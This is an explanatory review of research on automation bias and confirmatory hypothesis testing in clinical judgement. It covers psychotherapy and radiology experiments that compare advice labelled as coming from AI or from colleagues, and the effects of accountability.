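# Automation bias in clinical judgement: how the source of a hypothesis and clinician accountability change decisions

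## How clinicians test hypotheses, and how automation bias is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output too much weight and to check it too little against other evidence. Aviation researchers coined the term in the 1990s, after cockpit computers began to detect faults and recommend actions. The same concern now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine and mental health care, where software suggests diagnoses and a clinician usually makes the final decision. The more general question is how clinicians treat a hypothesis that someone or something else has suggested.

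A therapist is about to meet a new patient whose intake form reads "probable depression". A colleague may have written this after a short phone call, or an AI system may have generated it from a questionnaire. This raises three separate questions, and an experiment can settle one without settling the others. The first is whether the therapist will follow the note if it is wrong. The second is whether she will follow it more readily if it came from an AI system. The third is whether either tendency changes when she knows she will have to explain her diagnosis to a supervisor.

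### What a supplied hypothesis does to an interview

The hypothesis source is the clinician, other person or machine that a clinical hypothesis came from. Whatever its source, a hypothesis that the therapist has before meeting the patient can directly distort the therapist's estimate. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which early information pulls later judgement towards it, even when it is inaccurate or irrelevant. A therapist who starts from "probable depression" may adjust away from it as the patient talks, but not far enough. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, an experiment with pathologists, treat anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias.

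The note can also change which questions the therapist asks. She may use a confirmatory strategy, looking mainly for information that would support the hypothesis she already holds. She asks about poor sleep, appetite changes and hopelessness, and the patient says yes to each. But patients with other conditions would say yes too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of patients with depression sleep badly, and so do 70% of patients in the low phase of bipolar disorder. A "yes" to poor sleep then multiplies the odds of depression over bipolar disorder by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, so it barely helps her tell the two apart, even though it feels like support for depression.

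Now suppose she asks whether the patient has ever gone a week on very little sleep with unusual energy. Suppose also that 5% of depressed patients and 70% of bipolar patients would say yes. A "yes" divides the odds of depression by 14. A "no" multiplies them by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so the question that could count heavily against depression can also give it the best support.

Rosbach and colleagues distinguish this kind of selective information processing from undue reliance on a machine's suggestion. A therapist can rely unduly on an AI-generated note by accepting it without asking anything, or she can process information selectively by asking twenty questions that all seek to confirm the same hypothesis. A confirmatory strategy may also lead her to the right diagnosis but worsen her calibration, which is how closely her confidence matches how often she is right.

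### From the cockpit to the clinic

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in their work on aviation. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias includes commission errors, which are acting on wrong automated advice, and omission errors, which are missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies both to psychological practice. A therapist makes a commission error if she diagnoses depression because the software suggested it, although the patient has just described episodes of elation. She makes an omission error if she never asks about suicide because the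 software raised no alert.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment that shows how differently the two errors behave as evidence. Eighty students worked through simulated flights, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers warned them that the aid could err and that the gauges never did. On six of the 100 events the aid stayed silent, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average. Students without it missed 0.18. Since the events were the same, the aid must have caused the difference. (It also helped: students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events in all, against 84 for the others.)

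On six further events, the aid issued a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six. This figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no directives, so Skitka treated it as descriptive. The experiment also had no group that received the same false directives from a person.

Skitka then put the computer's message and the gauge reading side by side in a written scenario, each with its stated reliability. Seventy students chose which of two aircraft engines to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), they averaged 0.01. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant also averaged near zero, though people leaned towards whichever source called for action. Skitka concluded that commission errors arise because people fail to look at the other evidence,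 not because they look at it and discount it. These were students making choices on paper, with a gauge as the alternative to the computer. But if the conclusion carries over to the therapist, the main risk is that she will fail to ask for other evidence, rather than discount it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports automation bias in experts as well as novices and holds that training cannot prevent it. That seems right, although training may reduce some errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, students who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Their omission errors did not change.

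The concern has since moved into AI policy. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that over-reliance erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI with over 100 expert contributors, lists human oversight among the technical safeguards. Human oversight makes a person responsible for checking, correcting or rejecting an AI system's output. The report calls it essential in some safety-critical applications, but limited by automation bias and by how quickly people can make decisions.

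### Liking advice and using it

Unlike automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are defined by comparison with human advice. Algorithm aversion is giving advice less credit or weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more.

Researchers use the word reliance for what a person does with advice, as distinct from how they rate it, because the two can differ. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides to follow the advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged skin lesions with AI advice, and their trust in the system explained about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice.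 A survey in which doctors call AI untrustworthy is therefore weak evidence about what they will do with its output.

### Measuring how far advice moves a judgement

For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a clinician puts a patient's risk at 20%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it fully, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 from general research on advice and 0.54 from a study of general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with AI help.

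Neither figure measures error, because the formula takes no account of whether the advice was right. If advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, going halfway is usually sensible, so a weight of 0.5 can be good practice. The formula is also undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. Researchers often trim values outside the range from 0 to 1, which can hide strong reactions. One alternative divides the size of the shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice. It always stays between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the clinician moved towards the advice or away from it. If the clinician above had lowered the estimate from 20% to 10%, the weight of advice would be −0.25, while the alternative would give about 0.17 and make a rejection look like mild reliance.

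Measuring harm requires knowing which answers were correct. The negative consultation rate measures how often wrong advice leads people to abandon a correct answer. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. About 7% of all AI-aided estimates were negative consultations, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier studies in other specialties. Some of those reversals might have happened without the AI, because people who judge the same image twice do not always give the same number. The experiment had no second round without AI to measure how often estimates would have crossed the threshold anyway.

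The appropriate-reliance rates of Schemmer and colleagues ask for the first answer before the advice and then look only at cases where the two conflict:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to correct advice / times the person was first wrong and the advice was correct

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a correct answer / times the person was first correct and the advice was wrong

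A low first rate means under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice, and a low second rate means over-reliance, or accepting incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. One rate can also change without the other. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to AI advice about fake hotel reviews, the rate of switching to correct advice rose from about 30% to 39%, while the rate of keeping correct answers hardly changed (72% and 69%).

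The dermatologists each judged 24 sets of lesion images, and the AI advice was wrong on five. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they switched to the advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Under-reliance therefore led to far more errors in this experiment than over-reliance did, since the dermatologists kept 1,245 wrong answers despite correct advice and gave up 82 correct answers after wrong advice. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, but they would have scored 79% by copying the AI every time.

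A negative consultation rate means little without its denominator. The same 82 reversals make up 14% of the cases in which a right answer was followed by wrong advice, 7% of all cases with wrong advice, and 1.5% of all cases. The 1.5% is the figure to compare with the pathologists' 7%, though even that comparison is imperfect because the two AI systems erred at different rates.

The measures can also give different results for a single judgement. Küper and colleagues used a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant) and counted an answer on a malignant lesion as correct only above 60. A dermatologist who moves from 30 to 55 after advice of 80 has a weight of advice of 0.5, but is counted as not having switched.

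The therapist with the intake form reads the note before she meets the patient, so she has no first answer to record. Asking her for one would mean withholding the note, which changes the situation under study. When advice comes first, researchers therefore have to compare groups of clinicians who received different notes. None of these measures record which questions she asked, so researchers have to examine the interview itself to detect a confirmatory strategy.

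### Separating the machine from the advice

The design that isolates a machine effect tests right and wrong advice under both AI and human source labels. A source label is what participants are told about who or what produced the advice, whatever its true origin.

In an invented example, clinicians each read one vignette, a written or filmed case used in place of a real patient. For every vignette, some clinicians see a correct note and others see an incorrect one. The researchers randomly attribute each note to an AI system or a colleague. Another group sees no note, and 70% of that group reach the correct diagnosis.

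| Invented results: correct diagnoses | Right note | Wrong note | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | 85% | 50% | 35 points |
| Colleague label | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

With only the AI row, researchers could see that accuracy falls from 70% to 50% under wrong advice and conclude that clinicians relied on it. They couldn't tell whether clinicians deferred to it because it came from a machine. Accuracy also falls by 15 points when the same wrong advice is labelled as a colleague's, so the AI label accounts for only the other five points. Right notes raise accuracy by five points more under the AI label than under the colleague label. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong notes is therefore 35 points under the AI label and 25 under the colleague label. The machine effect is the ten-point difference between these gaps, which statisticians call an interaction. Comparing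 average accuracy would miss it, since the average is 67.5% under both labels.

Studies often test only advice attributed to AI, without comparing it with the same advice from a person. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy among the most experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. This is strong evidence that they relied on the advice, but the experiment didn't test the same wrong suggestion from a colleague. Sánchez also describes an experiment that attributed identical incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert. Physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, which Sánchez reads as a sign that the problem lies in how clinicians take advice under uncertainty.

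A finding of "similar" effects warrants some suspicion, because differences between differences are hard to estimate precisely. If each percentage in the invented example came from 100 clinicians, the 95% interval around the 20-point harm from wrong AI advice would run from about 7 to 33 points. The interval around the ten-point machine effect would run from about −7 to +27. Because that second interval includes zero, the study would establish the harm but fail to detect a real machine effect.

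The labels also have to differ only in whether the source is a machine or a human. If the AI's note includes a percentage and the colleague's does not, the difference in format may explain the result. Comparing an "AI system" with a "senior consultant" varies rank as well. Skitka's car and nuclear scenarios also suggest that people may favour a source simply because it recommends action.

### Why accountability needs its own factor

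Accountability means expecting to have to justify one's decisions to someone else. Under process accountability, the therapist must justify how she reached the diagnosis, for instance by telling a supervisor which alternatives she tested. Under outcome accountability, others judge her on how the decision turned out. Liability is a narrower term that means legal responsibility for harm to a patient.

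Researchers create these conditions through the instructions they give participants. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes a study of simulated investment decisions in which some participants expected to explain their decision process to the experimenter, and others the outcome they expected from their choice. Process accountability made self-serving choices less common, while outcome accountability made them more common. *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity* cites the view that process accountability is preferable because it encourages deliberate reasoning. However, Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine laboratory experiments and found no significant overall difference in performance between the two forms. Participants did better with outcome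 accountability on complex tasks and with process accountability on simple ones, but results varied widely even within those groups, and none of the tasks was clinical.

To test whether accountability changes how clinicians use advice, an experiment has to assign some of them to expect a review and others not to. Adding this to the design above doubles the four advice conditions to eight. If accountability raises accuracy under wrong notes by ten points for both labels, it makes clinicians more careful with advice in general and leaves the gap between machine and colleague unchanged. If accuracy rises only under the AI label, accountability reduces deference to machines specifically. The right notes are needed to detect clinicians who merely become more suspicious, since they will reject good advice along with bad. The larger design also reduces precision further. With 100 clinicians in each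 of the eight conditions, an estimate of how accountability changes the machine effect would have a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way.

Researchers have used parts of this design before. In cockpit studies, they held people accountable for decisions made with automated aids. A psychotherapy experiment from 2000 varied both the source of the hypothesis and accountability, but none of the sources was a machine.

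## The psychotherapy experiment on hypothesis source and accountability

Pfeiffer, Whelan and Martin (2000), in *Decision-making bias in psychotherapy*, showed 72 psychology doctoral students a videotaped interaction between a client and a therapist, and assessed how the students tested hypotheses about the client. Some students received a plausible hypothesis, some a less plausible one, and the rest formed their own. The researchers also held some students highly accountable for their responses and others minimally accountable.

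Students who were given a plausible hypothesis and students who formed their own were both more likely to use confirmatory strategies than students with a less plausible hypothesis. Accountability had no detectable effect on their strategies.

The study's abstract reports both results without percentages or test statistics. It also leaves out the wording of the hypotheses, the accountability instructions and the rules for coding a response as confirmatory. These details matter most for the accountability result, because a weak instruction or a coarse measure could also explain the null result.

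### Plausibility separated the groups

Two of the three groups received their hypothesis from someone else. The one given a plausible hypothesis behaved much like the group that had formed its own, and differently from the other group that received one. The "hypothesis source" in the paper's subtitle therefore doesn't explain the pattern. If this carries over to practice, a therapist who reads "probable depression" on an intake form may test that hypothesis as one-sidedly as she would test her own, provided it seems to fit the patient.

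The results show only that those two groups were roughly similar. If the researchers divided the students equally, each hypothesis group had 24 members. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the 95% interval around a difference between two groups of that size extends about 28 percentage points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect within that range from students thinking of the hypothesis themselves.

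The design also does not fully separate the effect of ownership from that of plausibility, because people presumably find their own hypotheses plausible. A cleaner experiment would give each student's own hypothesis to another student who had watched the same video, so that both would test the same idea but only one would have thought of it.

The results in the less plausible condition also have more than one possible explanation. Students may have doubted the hypothesis and looked for evidence against it, which would be good practice, or they may have replaced it with their own hypothesis and tried to confirm that. For example, a student who receives an unlikely hypothesis but privately suspects depression might ask only about depression. She would be using a confirmatory strategy, but a coder who compares her questions with the supplied hypothesis would miss it.

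Paramio (2026) reports in the review *Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making* that students in the experiment who developed their own hypotheses sought more confirmation than students who were given one. The experiment's abstract does not support this, because it groups the plausible supplied hypothesis with the self-generated one. The error makes supplied hypotheses look safer than they are, and would give unfounded reassurance about notes written by an AI system.

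A less plausible hypothesis can still be correct. The abstract reports no measure of accuracy, so readers cannot tell from it whether the students who sought confirmation understood the client less well. The researchers also did not compare advice from a person with advice from a machine, as later radiology experiments did by changing the label on the advice. The experiment is therefore evidence about how therapists examine a hypothesis, but only indirect evidence about whether they follow bad advice.

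### How much the accountability result can bear

With 72 students, the main comparison would have been between 36 highly accountable students and 36 minimally accountable ones. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. That is a large effect, meaning the average highly accountable student would be less confirmatory than about three-quarters of the minimally accountable students. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, which is still sizeable for a single instruction, the experiment would have had only about a 55% chance of detecting it.

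Accountability might also help only in some conditions. It could make students more careful with a plausible hypothesis while changing little for those who already doubted theirs. Testing this means comparing the six combinations of hypothesis and accountability, each with about 12 students if the groups were equal. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, and few psychological interventions have effects that large.

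The difference in accountability between the two conditions may also have been small, however firmly the researchers worded the instruction. Supervisors routinely review what trainee therapists do, so students in the minimal condition may have expected some scrutiny anyway. The timing of the instruction may matter as well. Students who learn beforehand that they must justify their responses can think more widely, while those who learn it after forming a view may put their effort into defending that view.

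It is also unclear whether an accountable therapist should ask fewer confirmatory questions. A therapist who expects her supervisor to ask why she diagnosed depression would probably prepare by asking about each diagnostic criterion for depression, and a coder might well count all of those questions as confirmatory. She would have a different task if she were told to justify ruling out the alternatives. The abstract mentions accountability for "their responses", which doesn't make clear whether the students expected to defend their reasoning, their conclusions or both.

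Paramio takes the null result to suggest that wanting to be accurate is not enough to overcome the bias. That may be true, but this experiment is not strong enough evidence for it. Experiments with automated aids have found benefits from some forms of accountability, so a general claim that accountability doesn't work would be wrong. The result is still evidence against a large effect of this particular instruction on trainees responding to a recorded session.

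### Do other therapists do the same?

The finding that therapists often look for confirmation has more support. *The clinical gut* (Jacinto Braga, 2021), a dissertation on therapists' intuitive judgements, cites it alongside a 1993 study by Haverkamp in which therapists formulated questions that would confirm their hypotheses about a client's problem.

Counselling students show a similar preference when they select evidence from a written account. Gharibian Gharghani (2014), in *Counselor Confirmation Bias*, a dissertation supervised by Douglas Strohmer, asked 31 master's and doctoral counselling students to pick out the parts of a client's story that mattered for testing a hypothesis. Participants in several earlier studies had favoured confirming information on this task. These students searched the internet first, because easy access to other information might broaden their view, but they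 still favoured confirming information. Their hours of experience with clients made no significant difference, though a sample of 31 could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024), in *Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning*, found the same preference among licensed psychologists in the United States, so the students' inexperience may not explain it. The 149 participants in their first experiment had an average of 18 years' experience. Each read a vignette about Mr G, whose symptoms could fit either alcohol use disorder or antisocial personality disorder (a long-standing pattern of disregarding other people's rights). The psychologists ranked four possible diagnoses, then chose between two questions for testing the one they ranked first. Of the 141 who chose, 130 (92%) took the question designed to confirm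 it.

In a second experiment, 131 other psychologists made three such choices in a row. Of these, 90% chose the confirmatory question the first time, 84% the second and 77% the third, and 67% chose it every time. They received no answers between choices, so they could not adjust their next question after a surprising reply. Neal and colleagues acknowledge that some may also have meant to ask about the alternative later, as they could in a real interview.

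These psychologists formed their own hypotheses, so the experiments correspond to only one of the three groups in the 2000 study. Neal and colleagues varied whether a court or an employer had referred Mr G and found no significant effect on the initial diagnosis in either experiment. But the referral, unlike many intake notes, didn't include a suggested diagnosis.

### When a confirmatory question is reasonable

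Neal and colleagues call the confirmatory choice rational because it would produce relevant information. They still consider it the weaker choice, because the answer to the other question could show in one step that the psychologist was on the wrong track, while the confirmatory question would leave more work to do whatever the answer.

This argument is less convincing for some of the questions than for others. Psychologists who favoured antisocial personality disorder could ask whether Mr G had shown a pervasive disregard for other people's rights since at least the age of 15. This is a diagnostic criterion, so a "no" would count heavily against the diagnosis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer would be "yes" for 98% of people with the disorder and 40% of similar patients without it. A "yes" would then multiply the odds of the disorder by about 2.5, and a "no" would divide them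 by 30. So a psychologist may expect a "yes" and still be asking a question that could seriously undermine her hypothesis.

A question meant to disconfirm a diagnosis can be a weak test of it. Psychologists who favoured alcohol use disorder could ask whether Mr G had a personality disorder that might explain his symptoms, but the two conditions often occur together. Neal and colleagues cite research suggesting that up to two-thirds of people with a substance use disorder may also meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder. If that proportion held for patients like Mr G, the answer would be "yes" for two-thirds of those with alcohol use disorder and for everyone with only the personality disorder, so a "yes" would divide the odds of alcohol use disorder by just 1.5. Answering the question also requires a diagnosis rather than an observation, so the psychologist would have to do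 much of the assessment first.

The 92% therefore shows a very strong preference, but it doesn't show that 92% of these psychologists reasoned badly. To establish that, researchers would need to know how likely each answer was under each diagnosis, and whether the psychologists' choices led them to the wrong diagnosis.

A confirmatory question misleads when a rival explanation predicts the same answer, as with poor sleep in depression and bipolar disorder. Jacinto Braga gives the example of a therapist who thinks depression is keeping a client isolated, although the client may have social anxiety and avoid events for fear of being judged. Asking about more missed parties won't help, because both explanations predict them. The therapist could ask whether the client still enjoys things he does alone, or whether he would go to a party if he felt sure of a friendly reception, because the two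 explanations predict different answers to these questions.

Ambiguous details also cause trouble because a therapist can fit them into whatever she already believes. Jacinto Braga tested this with recordings of fictitious clients who described signs of depression mixed with details that fitted it poorly, such as eager plans to travel with friends. In the first experiment, 77 participants with no training in clinical psychology rated depression as less likely when the recording paused for them to make judgements along the way than when they heard it straight through. In a later experiment, where the recording suggested two diagnoses that were hard to combine, listeners did not settle on a single one even without the pauses.

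Pausing changes how people take in information, whereas an accountability instruction only gives them a reason to take more care. This might help explain why the instruction had no visible effect in 2000, since a therapist following a live conversation has little spare attention, even if she is motivated. But the evidence for pausing is still thin. The participants were not therapists, and the clients had no true diagnosis, so a lower rating for depression was not necessarily more accurate. Neal and colleagues recommend that professionals do something similar by writing down the evidence for and against each element of a judgement as they go, though their experiments did not test this.

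### A study that found little bias

In *Is clinical decision-making in stepped-care psychological services influenced by heuristics and biases?*, Michael, Kellett and Delgadillo (2023) tried to bias practitioners' decisions and mostly failed. The 133 participants were psychological wellbeing practitioners, who assess patients and deliver brief treatments for anxiety and depression in England's National Health Service (NHS). Each read two vignettes, about patients named Jack and Chloe. One vignette, chosen at random, opened with emotionally striking details that made the patient seem complicated, highly distressed and potentially difficult to work with. The researchers expected this first impression to act as an anchor and pull later decisions away from clinical guidelines.

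For each patient, the practitioners decided whether therapy was suitable, whether to keep to the standard treatment, and whether to continue it or refer the patient to something more intensive. They scored one point for every decision that followed the guidelines. The striking details made no significant difference to the total score for either patient.

The effects on individual decisions were less consistent. In Chloe's case, the details cut the odds of keeping to the standard treatment by about 70%. In Jack's case, they roughly quadrupled the odds of following the guidelines on whether to continue treatment, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Michael and colleagues note that neither effect appeared in the other vignette and suggest that random variation may explain the unexpected effect in Jack's case.

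Chloe's result was not repeated for the same decision about Jack, but this is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. The estimate for Jack had a standard error of about 4,586, on a scale where 1 is already large. An error this large typically occurs when everyone in one group gives the same answer. The model couldn't measure the effect in Jack's case, so the result doesn't show that there was none. The estimate was also in the same direction as Chloe's.

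The score ran from 0 to 3, but every practitioner judged both patients suitable for therapy, so only two decisions could make scores differ. Opposite effects on those two decisions could also cancel out in the total. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a large effect, so they could have missed smaller ones.

Even taken at face value, the result doesn't contradict the 2000 experiment. Michael and colleagues gave practitioners a vivid first impression instead of a diagnosis to test, and recorded treatment decisions instead of questions. A therapist can ask one-sided questions and still choose the treatment that the guidelines recommend. The study suggests that a slanted introduction won't reliably distort trained practitioners' decisions when they have clear rules to follow.

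Michael and colleagues suggest that the striking details may have had less effect because psychological wellbeing practitioners discuss their cases in supervision every week, which gives them a lot of practice in making guideline-based decisions. Weekly supervision is a much stronger form of accountability than an instruction given once in an experiment. But all the practitioners worked in a service that provides it, so the study had no unsupervised group for comparison.

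## Radiology advice labelled as coming from AI or from a colleague

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared machine and human sources of advice, which the psychotherapy experiment did not do. They gave physicians identical diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, telling some that it came from an AI system and others that it came from a radiologist. Sánchez's review appears to describe the same experiment.

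### One set of advice, two labels

The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. All practised in the United States or Canada, with an average of six years' experience. Each worked through eight cases online. Every case included a short patient history, an X-ray they could zoom and adjust, and advice consisting of findings and a primary diagnosis. Human experts produced all the advice. Each participant received accurate advice on six cases and inaccurate advice on two, where plausible false findings supported the wrong diagnosis.

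One group read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the other that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions gave the source a record "on par with experts in the field", so neither adviser was presented as more accurate. The human label still meant different things to different participants, because Dr Johnson would be a peer to a radiologist but a specialist to an emergency physician.

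For each case, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to say how far they agreed with the findings, how useful the findings were, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. The average of these four answers was their rating of the advice. They also accepted the suggested diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and typed an alternative.

Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when they thought it came from AI (p = 0.001). The other physicians rated it 0.22 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.165). Gaube and colleagues conclude that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion, but the data don't establish that radiologists were more averse than the others, because the two estimates differ by 0.31 points with a standard error of about 0.22.

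The label did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy in either group. It also did not significantly change the gap in accuracy between cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice, but the experiment measured this effect imprecisely. For radiologists, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.4 to about 1.5, where 1 means no effect. If the label made no difference to right advice, a ratio of 0.4 could mean that 50% of radiologists rejected wrong advice under one label and 29% under the other. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice misleads physicians under either label, but weaker evidence that it misleads them equally.

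### How much the wrong advice cost

Gaube and colleagues write that radiologists performed "40.10% better" with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 37.53% better. These figures must be percentage points. Of the 138 radiologists, 39 rejected both pieces of inaccurate advice, 61 rejected one and 38 accepted both, so together they rejected about 50% of it. Adding 40 points gives about 90% with accurate advice. A relative increase of 40% would give only 71%, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that just 2.9% of radiologists got half or fewer of their eight cases right.

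| | Correct with accurate advice | Correct with inaccurate advice | Wrong on both inaccurate cases | Right on both inaccurate cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | about 90% | about 50% | 27.5% | 28.3% |
| Internal and emergency physicians | about 75% | about 38% | 41.7% | 17.3% |

The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how much of the 40-point gap came from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice harming. If the radiologists would have scored 85% alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 35 points and right advice raised it by five. If they would have scored 65% alone, wrong advice lowered it by 15 points and right advice raised it by 25. Gaube and colleagues chose this design because checking a suggestion is a different task from diagnosing a case from scratch, which is a fair reason when the aim is to compare two labels.

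The scoring also slightly overstates participants' accuracy. When the advice was wrong, any rejection counted as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician typed another wrong one, so the 50% and 38% are upper limits. The response form may have had the opposite effect, because accepting the advice took a click while rejecting it meant typing a diagnosis. That could have led hurried participants to agree under either label. Participants were anonymous, took part for a raffle entry and had no real patient to treat, so they had almost no accountability.

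Participants also saw the advice before recording their own view, so a radiologist who accepted a wrong diagnosis may have abandoned a correct one or made the same mistake independently. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, whereas software can display its answer first and prompt them to look for features that fit it. The experiment used the same order for both labels, so it couldn't detect any extra harm that AI advice does in practice by arriving earlier.

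Gaube and colleagues call physicians "susceptible" if they followed wrong advice in both of the cases where they received it. This group included 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, about 25% would follow it both times by luck alone, which is close to the actual figure. The same calculation for the other physicians gives about 39%. Some physicians may well be more easily misled than others, but two cases each provide little evidence of it. None of the personal characteristics measured predicted who would be susceptible.

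Differences between the cases are clearer. The gap between right and wrong advice was large on two X-rays chosen because human readers are known to often miss abnormalities behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. An adviser who overlooks the same places as the physician does little to prevent these errors.

### Why a lower rating need not mean less reliance

The radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed software had produced it, but the label had no detectable effect on how well they diagnosed. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings reflected what participants thought they ought to say.

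Another reason is that ratings are a matter of degree, but radiologists either accept or reject a diagnosis, so the average rating can fall noticeably while few decisions change. If a radiologist accepts any diagnosis she rates at 4 or above, and the AI label lowers all her ratings by half a point, she still accepts a suggestion that drops from 5.3 to 4.8. The label changes her decision only on suggestions she would otherwise have rated between 4 and 4.5.

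Two of the four questions were also about the source of the advice rather than the case. A radiologist can distrust CHEST-AI in general and still agree that a particular X-ray shows a broken rib, because she can see the break herself.

Intensive care doctors showed a similar gap between opinion and behaviour in an experiment by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The 86 doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Depending on the patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI system's suggested doses, or the AI doses with a simple explanation. The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained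 advice more closely. Their general attitude to AI was also not significantly associated with how closely they followed its advice.

Unlike the X-ray experiment, this one included a condition in which doctors prescribed without advice. AI suggestions shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from these unaided doses, and other doctors' doses shifted them by 70. Only the AI shift was statistically significant. This does not show that doctors preferred advice from machines, because the other doctors' doses were real prescriptions that differed from the AI's, and the advice therefore varied in content as well as source.

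### A follow-up in which the advice was always right

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes a second experiment by the same group, run about two years after the first with the same X-rays and the same two labels. The group recruited 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency physicians. This time all the advice was correct, and on half the cases, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The analysis excluded two of the eight cases because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from the other.

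Accuracy was highest when advice had both the AI label and arrows, at about 95% for radiologists and 87% for non-specialists. Non-specialists given this advice were nearly as accurate as radiologists given advice without arrows from "Dr Johnson" (88%). Across both groups, the AI label roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer when the advice had no arrows (p = 0.007). With arrows, the estimates imply that the label increased the odds by only about 20%, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Within each profession, the label raised accuracy by three or four percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

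Since the advice was never wrong, a correct answer was one that agreed with it. The extra accuracy under the AI label could come from closer attention to the X-ray or from greater willingness to go along with a machine. These would have opposite effects when the AI is wrong, and an experiment without wrong advice can't separate them. The result is still some evidence of algorithm appreciation in physicians' behaviour, which the first experiment had not found.

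The abstract also states that physicians rated AI advice higher than human advice, but the paper's own analysis doesn't support this. The estimated difference was 0.03 points on the seven-point scale (p = 0.771), and the discussion reports no convincing evidence of either aversion to AI advice or appreciation of it. So in the second experiment, radiologists no longer rated AI advice lower, but they didn't rate it higher either. Their confidence in their own diagnoses did rise, by 0.32 points, when the advice was labelled as coming from AI.

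For correct advice without arrows, the average rating under the AI label rose from 4.96 in the first experiment to 5.28 in the second, while the rating under the human label stayed almost the same (5.28 and 5.26). Gaube and colleagues think the errors in the first experiment may explain this, because other research finds that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. Nobody told participants which advice was wrong, so only those who noticed an error could hold it against the source. The difference between the groups in the first experiment is consistent with this. Radiologists marked wrong advice down by a full point and the other physicians by only 0.4, and the AI label clearly lowered ratings only among radiologists.

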